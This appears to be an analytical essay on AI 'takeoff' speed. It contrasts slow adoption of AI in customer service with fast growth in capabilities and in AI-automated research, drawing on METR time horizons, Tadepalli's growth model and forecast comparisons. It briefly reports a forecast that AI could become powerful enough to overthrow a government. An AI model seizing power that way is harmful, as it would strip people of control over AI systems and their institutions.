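Slow adoption in customer service is evidence that AI will change the economy later than its abilities suggest. It is weak evidence about how fast those abilities will grow, because AI developers can automate their own research whether or not contact centres buy their products. The lag also doesn't guarantee that the change will be gradual. If every company faces the same delay, jobs will disappear later but just as suddenly.

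### Three meanings of takeoff

Many people in the AI field expect AI to become good at improving itself, after which its abilities would "take off" (Naam 2026, *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, introduction). Takeoff speed is how fast AI goes from roughly human-level ability to abilities or economic effects far beyond that. People use "takeoff" for three developments, and any of them can be fast while the others are slow.

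One is growth in what the best models can do. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, measures this with a time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for a task that the model completes half of the time. On METR's tasks, which are mostly about software, the time horizon was about an hour in March 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that public models now reach up to 27 hours and that the time horizon doubles about every 3.6 months.

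Another is the automation of AI research inside the laboratories that build these models. Useful measures are the share of research tasks that AI completes and how much this speeds up the laboratories' progress.

The last is economy-wide change in output, wages and employment. The research organisation Epoch AI uses sustained economic growth above 5% a year as a milestone, while American growth has rarely been far from 2%.

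Forecasts depend heavily on which meaning is chosen. In a large survey of AI researchers, the median estimate was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task but 2116 for the full automation of labour, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*. Few of the researchers probably expected companies to leave such machines unused for 69 years. Rewording a question about the same milestone can shift the answers by 10 to 15 years, so the gap is poor evidence of how long they expect adoption to take.

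### How slow adoption could hold back AI itself

AI developers use revenue to pay for computing power, so weak sales could slow their research. Customer service alone probably isn't a large enough market to make much difference. Suppose the world's 15.3 million representatives each handle 10,000 contacts a year, and AI agents come to handle half of those contacts for $1 each. If 10 cents of each dollar goes to the language model's developer, as in the earlier pricing example, developers would earn about $8 billion a year. OpenAI and Anthropic together were already earning $100 billion a year by July 2026, according to *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026).

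The missing revenue would matter more if developers sold the AI agents themselves and kept everything customers paid, about $77 billion a year. It would matter far more if all office work lagged as customer service has. Erdil (2025), in *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*, estimates that people earn about $20 trillion a year worldwide for work they could do remotely. Dylan Patel, founder of the research firm SemiAnalysis, said on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast that about a third of new computing power goes to OpenAI and Anthropic, so a long shortfall in their revenue would affect how much computing power companies build.

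Slow adoption also gives developers fewer real conversations to learn from, but they can improve their training data in other ways. *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026) describes a study by Dwarkesh Patel and Jerry Han, a Princeton student, of public data and model designs from 2019 to 2026. They found that better data explained more of the progress in pretraining than better designs did. Pretraining is the stage in which a model learns to predict text. The data improved mainly because AI researchers found better ways to filter it and generate it artificially.

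Developers also buy simulated workplaces, where hired experts set the tasks and success criteria. *Making sense of Recursive Self Improvement* (invertedpassion, 2026) puts this industry at $10 billion. A simulated contact centre can teach a model to follow rules and use tools, but only real customers can show whether a problem comes back a week later. Slow adoption therefore probably holds back customer service software more than it does AI in general.

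Automating customer service would have a small direct effect on economic output. At the median wage, the 2.67 million American representatives earn about $119 billion a year, or 1.6% of the $7.4 trillion that Erdil estimates Americans earn for work they could do from home. If AI did all of the representatives' work and they found equally productive jobs elsewhere, American output would rise once, by roughly 0.4%. Spread over ten years, that increase would be too small to notice in the growth figures.

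### Five doublings in 18 months

Suppose contact centres take 18 months to put a new ability to use. This is also the average time left on three-year outsourcing contracts that began at different times. If the lag is L months and ability doubles every d months, the best AI is ahead of the AI in use by a factor of

2^(L/d)

At METR's doubling time of 3.6 months, an 18-month lag is five doublings, or a factor of 32. When the best public models have a time horizon of 27 hours, the contact centres would be using models with a time horizon of about 50 minutes. This is fairly close to METR's figure of about an hour for March 2025.

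The factor depends heavily on the doubling time. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) gives a range of four to seven months. At seven months, the same lag produces a factor of only six.

Most contacts take only a few minutes, so an AI that can handle tasks 32 times as long won't necessarily resolve 32 times as many contacts. If failure were equally likely in each minute of human work, the older model's 50-minute time horizon would already let it complete 90% of eight-minute contacts, and a 27-hour horizon would raise that to 99.7%. Yet the best system in CRM-Agent-Bench completed only 68% of the customer support tasks. Time horizons on software tasks are therefore a poor guide to performance in customer service, where requests are often short but the AI agent has to follow a company's particular rules.

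Benchmarks may also exaggerate what AI can do in real workplaces. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares benchmark-based estimates with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. The tasks that AI completes 80% of the time were 33 times as long in the benchmark-based estimates as in OpenAI's data, and 41 times as long as in Google's.

A factor of 33 is almost exactly five doublings, so a benchmark that overstated task length by this much would look just like an 18-month lag, even at a company that used every new model on its release day. Comparing benchmarks with employment therefore doesn't show whether adoption is slow or the benchmarks overstate what AI can do.

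Naam derived his estimates from a broader index of AI ability, so they aren't METR's own measurements. For the best model in early September, his method gives 26.7 hours at 80% success, while Todd thinks METR's measure is on track for about six hours by the end of the year. But Naam puts the figure inside OpenAI at about 12 minutes, so even six hours would be 30 times as long.

### Late effects and gradual effects

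Suppose a new model can do the work of 300 of a provider's 1,000 representatives. If every client needs exactly 18 months to connect it, no jobs are lost for 18 months, and then 300 disappear in a single month. If each client instead waits for a three-year contract to expire, and the contracts expire evenly over time, the average delay is still 18 months, but the provider loses only about eight jobs a month for three years. With annual turnover of 25%, about 21 representatives leave each month anyway, so the provider wouldn't have to dismiss anyone.

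Turnover similarly spreads out the effect when companies avoid layoffs. At 21 departures a month, the provider needs a little over 14 months to lose 300 people. A right to reach a person, such as Spain's, delays automation and also keeps some of the work for people for as long as enough customers insist on it.

Differences between clients soften the effect less if AI becomes more valuable with every doubling. In the contract example, some clients have just adopted the latest AI while others are up to three years behind. If AI's value to a client doubled every 3.6 months, the most up-to-date clients would account for most of the total value, and the total would be the same as if every client were only ten months behind. Research might work this way, but customer service probably doesn't, because an AI agent can't do better than resolve every contact.

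Waiting can also make the eventual change larger. Much of the work of connecting AI to a billing system doesn't depend on which model the company uses, so a company that spends 18 months on it can then switch straight to the newest model and gain five doublings at once. Its representatives would see little change during those 18 months, then a much larger one than the original model could have caused.

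### Why the economy may change slowly

The economist Tyler Cowen is optimistic about what AI will be able to do but guesses that it will add only half a percentage point to annual economic growth. One reason he gives in *Why I think AI take-off is relatively slow* (Cowen, 2025) is that when some activities become much more productive, the slower ones make up a growing share of the economy. Many of these, he argues, depend on government and won't adopt AI quickly or use it well. For example, even if AI produced ten times as many good ideas for drugs, the time regulators take to approve them would limit progress.

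Cowen also uses the O-ring model, in which the weakest contributor determines how well a whole group performs. In basketball, for example, opponents can keep attacking the worst defender. He expects people to become the weakest contributors as AI improves, so much of the extra intelligence will be wasted when AI has to work with them.

Customer service has similar limits. In the earlier staffing example, simple contacts take up 240 of the representatives' 720 minutes, so an AI agent that resolved all of them perfectly and for free would cut the work by only a third. To cut it further, AI would have to be able to handle the difficult contacts, and the phone company would have to allow it to do so.

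At Cowen's rate, an economy that would otherwise grow by 2% a year would be about 16% larger after 30 years than it would have been without AI. He expects AI to spread faster than electricity, which took up to 40 years. In a later talk, he said one person with AI agents could probably already do the work of a whole think tank, but he called it "very, very, very wrong" to expect people to rebuild everything within a year or two.

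The think tank is also a reason to doubt how long his obstacles will last, because its founder doesn't have to persuade existing staff to change. If new companies can serve customers with very few people, they can grow while old ones are still reorganising. This would be hardest in industries that new competitors rarely enter, such as phone networks.

Ege Erdil, now at Google DeepMind, argued in 2025 that AI can't speed up its own development very far through better software alone, because researchers also need computing power for experiments and data from the real world. The supply of both can grow fast enough only if the whole economy grows much faster, which requires AI to have automated a large part of it first. If he is right, slow adoption in offices delays the growth of AI's abilities as well as its economic effects.

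Erdil used revenue to estimate when AI would fully automate remote work. If sales by Nvidia, the main maker of AI chips, had kept growing at the same percentage rate, they would have matched the pay for all remote work in seven or eight years. But he expected growth to slow, as it had for internet companies, whose revenue doubled every year in the 1990s but has doubled at most twice since, after inflation. He therefore expected full automation to take about 20 years, with a 30% chance that it would take ten.

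The sceptic in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) now has a median forecast of 2040 for full automation. He gives a 10% to 20% chance that AI research will speed itself up dramatically within three years using a roughly fixed amount of computing power, so even he considers a very fast takeoff a serious possibility. His opponent, Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, puts the chance of such a speed-up above 50%.

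Others expect a slow takeoff for reasons that have little to do with adoption. In *Lossy self-improvement* (2026), the AI researcher Nathan Lambert argues that AI helps to improve itself but that this won't lead to a fast takeoff. He still expects a year or more of rapid progress at the frontier.

### Why AI research may not have to wait

In 2025, Dwarkesh Patel argued that companies were slow to adopt AI because the models lacked something important, above all the ability to learn on the job. In November 2026, he announced that he had changed his mind about how soon superintelligence would arrive. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030.

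In the discussion that followed, Patel stood by that explanation, saying that AI is still worse than people at almost everything and that poor learning limits its usefulness at work. But he no longer thinks that AI must learn better before it can speed up research. He expects AI that is very good at research to find better ways for models to learn, and the resulting models to be good at other work too. Both his old view and his new one are therefore consistent with contact centres still needing people.

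Patel bases much of his argument on mathematics, where AI went from struggling with school competitions in 2024 to solving a Millennium Prize problem in 2026. AI advanced quickly there because a computer can check a proof. He thinks AI research is similar, because a laboratory can test whether a new method makes training cheaper or a model better without a deep theory of why it works. Improvements also tend to be useful beyond their original purpose. For example, researchers invented the transformer for translation, and it is now the design behind today's language models.

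Not all research is so easy to check. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. If AI can't choose good questions, people will still have to, and the number they can think of may limit how much research speeds up.

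OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 18 November, reports that in October the company's own coding agents, which write and run programs, completed an estimated 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but at only 25% of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models.

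OpenAI is close to an ideal place to adopt AI because it builds the models, its staff are experts, and it doesn't need a client's permission. The coding agents still failed more than half of these tasks, which suggests that reorganisation isn't the only thing holding AI back. But their success rate doubled in seven months, while the share of customer service leaders who had cut staff because of AI went from 20% to 21% over a similar period. The two figures measure different things, but they show that an office's staffing can change little while AI research moves quickly.

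When AI gets better at individual research tasks, the whole laboratory doesn't speed up by the same amount. In a September post, OpenAI warned that its overall progress would probably be slower than measures of task success suggest, because research has many possible bottlenecks. People still decided which questions to study and which results to pursue.

METR tried to measure overall progress at Anthropic and found that the models' abilities were improving about twice as fast (range: 1.3 to three times) as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI probably caused most of the acceleration. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, adds that METR saw no bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further. But outsiders can't check much of this because, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic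 in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

Some people expect very rapid change on this evidence, and their forecasts do not depend on contact centres adopting AI. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculates that a simple extrapolation would produce superintelligence within a year, though she calls it naive. Paul Christiano, who recently joined OpenAI's board, gives a one in three chance that within a year AI could be powerful enough to overthrow the government, unless developers slow down (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*).

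### The adoption assumption in a growth model

Tadepalli models how AI research could speed itself up. A is the level of AI technology, R is research output, and technology improves at the rate

dA/dt = δ R^λ A^(1−β)

The constant δ sets the overall speed. λ is at most 1, because researchers working in parallel duplicate some of each other's work. β is positive, because new ideas become harder to find.

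Better technology raises research output in two ways. It increases the share of research tasks that AI can do (capability), and it lets the same computers do more of this work (efficiency). Progress speeds itself up without limit only if both of these ratios are greater than 1:

- efficiency: λη / β
- capability: λμ / ((1 − σ)β)

η measures how strongly better technology raises efficiency, and μ how strongly it shrinks the share of tasks that only people can do. σ, which lies between 0 and 1, measures how easily extra work on one task can make up for too little work on another.

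Tadepalli estimates the efficiency ratio at 1.07 (margin of error 0.45 to 2.52), so each doubling of cumulative research would produce slightly more than one doubling of what the computers can do. The capability ratio is 3.45 (margin of error 0.60 to 8.22). In simulations that allow for the uncertainty in every number, an explosion happens 49% of the time. That share rises to 85% in the fifth of simulations with the fastest efficiency progress and falls to zero in the slowest fifth.

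Tadepalli's model doesn't include customers. It holds the number of human researchers and the amount of computing power fixed, so a laboratory needs no extra revenue and the rest of the economy can't affect the result. If contact centres adopted AI ten years later, the model would still give a probability of 49%.

The model assumes that the laboratory always divides work between people and AI in the best possible way, so the laboratory starts using each new ability immediately. Suppose the first new generation of AI takes six months of research, and each generation makes research 1.5 times as fast. Five generations would take about 16 months, and any number of later ones would arrive within 18 months of the start. If the laboratory needed another two months to put each generation to work, five generations would take about 26 months, and later ones would always be more than two months apart.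 A fixed lag in the laboratory would therefore slow the acceleration itself, rather than only postponing AI's effects as it does in customer service.

Erdil's argument depends on a shortage of computing power for training or experiments. In Tadepalli's model, computing power is used to run AI researchers, and Tadepalli makes clear that the model doesn't cover such shortages. If experiments are the bottleneck, the laboratory has to buy more computers, and revenue from the rest of the economy matters again. The disagreement about takeoff therefore depends largely on how much AI research can achieve with the computers the laboratory already has, which employment figures from Manila or Ohio can't settle.

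### How typical customer service is

Adoption has been faster in software than in customer service, and slower in some parts of medicine. The table compares conditions in three kinds of work.

| | Software at AI developers | Customer service | Radiology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking the result | Often takes minutes, by running the code | May take until the customer comes back or the next bill arrives | May take months, as the illness develops |
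| Who decides to use AI | Often the programmer | Client and provider | Hospital, within medical rules |
| Legal protection for workers | Little | Little, apart from laws such as Spain's | Medical licence |
| Change so far | Heaviest users at OpenAI spent seven times as much on coding agents after one summer | US employment fell by about 5% in 2025 | Number of US radiologists rose by 10% in a decade |

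Patel reports that at OpenAI, the tenth of researchers who used coding agents most went from spending about $1,000 a day each to over $7,000. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that some now spend up to $23,000 a day. At Anthropic, AI led more than 26% of research and development work by August, up from less than 1% in February. These companies are the most eager to use AI, so programmers at an ordinary company may well be slower to adopt it.

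Programmers can adopt AI quickly because they can usually test its work before anyone else relies on it, they already have access to the files it needs, and they can undo a mistake. An AI agent that refunds a customer's roaming charge has none of these advantages until the phone company provides them.

A forecast that accounts for only one of a job's tasks can fail badly. Geoffrey Hinton's prediction about radiologists accounted only for reading scans, and Bolt (2026) reports in *The 'Godfather of AI' Was Wrong* that he has admitted it was wrong.

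Customer service should be easier to automate than most office work because its tasks are short, workers need no licence, and high turnover lets companies shrink without layoffs. If American contact centres still need several years to automate, insurance claims departments and law firms will probably need at least as long. But low wages make Philippine contact centres a special case, so forecasters shouldn't apply their slow pace to expensive office workers in rich countries. Work in which one person can adopt AI and check the result alone may change much sooner.

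### Forecasts that were too low and too high

In October 2026 Todd compared 18 months of AI forecasts with what had happened. Almost everyone had underestimated AI's abilities and revenue. Superforecasters (people with an excellent record of predicting world events) and the general public had underestimated progress most.

| Subject | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of difficult mathematics | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
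| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR time horizon at 80% success | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| AI solving a famous open problem in mathematics | About 2054 (median of AI researchers) | September 2026 |
| Combined annual revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
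| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | 4% by the end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% |

Todd's own forecasts for the two tests were higher than most people's and still far too low. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, also underestimated progress. In January 2026 she predicted a time horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year. By early March, a new model had reached about 12 hours, and she considered her prediction much too cautious (Cotra 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*).

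Forecasts about jobs did not follow this pattern. Todd and most other forecasters expected no large effect on employment or economic output by now, and he thinks they were right. People such as Hinton predicted much too large an effect, as did Gartner, whose predicted savings in contact centres were several times too large. They seem to have inferred how many workers companies would need directly from what AI could do or would soon be able to do.

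These errors are compatible. A forecaster can expect AI to improve faster than most people think and still expect companies to replace workers more slowly than its abilities suggest. The share of work tasks done with AI's help was also higher than most people expected, but it was only 5.7%, and a company can use AI for that share of its tasks without employing fewer people.

### Practical rules for forecasters

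A forecast should specify a measurable outcome. "AI will take over customer service" could refer to an ability, a share of contacts or a number of jobs. A forecast that American contact centres will need half as many hours of human work per contact by 2030 is specific enough to be proved wrong. It also separates the change in work per contact from growth in the number of contacts, whereas a forecast of total employment would combine the two.

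Recent trends and developers' predictions have been better guides to AI abilities than cautious expert opinion. Todd found that when company leaders expected an advance within six months, anyone who allowed six to 18 months for it would have forecast well. This correction is based on only 18 months of forecasts, and he doesn't show that it works for forecasts about jobs.

To forecast adoption, it helps to list what each company is waiting for and estimate when the wait will end, using contract expiry dates, attrition rates and the dates new laws take effect. Combining these estimates across companies gives a range of lags, which shows both when jobs might disappear and how suddenly. A single average hides this, as the two providers with an 18-month delay show. Forecasters should also allow for delays that shrink as AI becomes able to do more of the integration work.

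Different kinds of takeoff need different warning signs. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* suggests that people who expect slow progress should reconsider if AI completes software projects lasting several weeks on its own, or if it automates more than half of AI research. OpenAI's 46% figure covers only tasks of two to four hours that researchers chose to hand over, so it isn't close to the second threshold. To judge whether workers need help, governments should watch hiring and layoffs instead.

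Forecasters can then combine the two kinds of evidence. Suppose a forecaster gives a 30% chance that by 2029 AI will match a skilled remote worker at nearly everything. They also estimate that the chance of the number of American customer service representatives halving by 2032 is 60% if AI reaches that level and 10% if it doesn't. The overall probability of halving is 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.1, or 25%. If AI research speeds up sharply, they can raise the 30% without changing the 60%. If companies with excellent AI agents keep their staff, they should lower the 60%, even if the models continue to improve.
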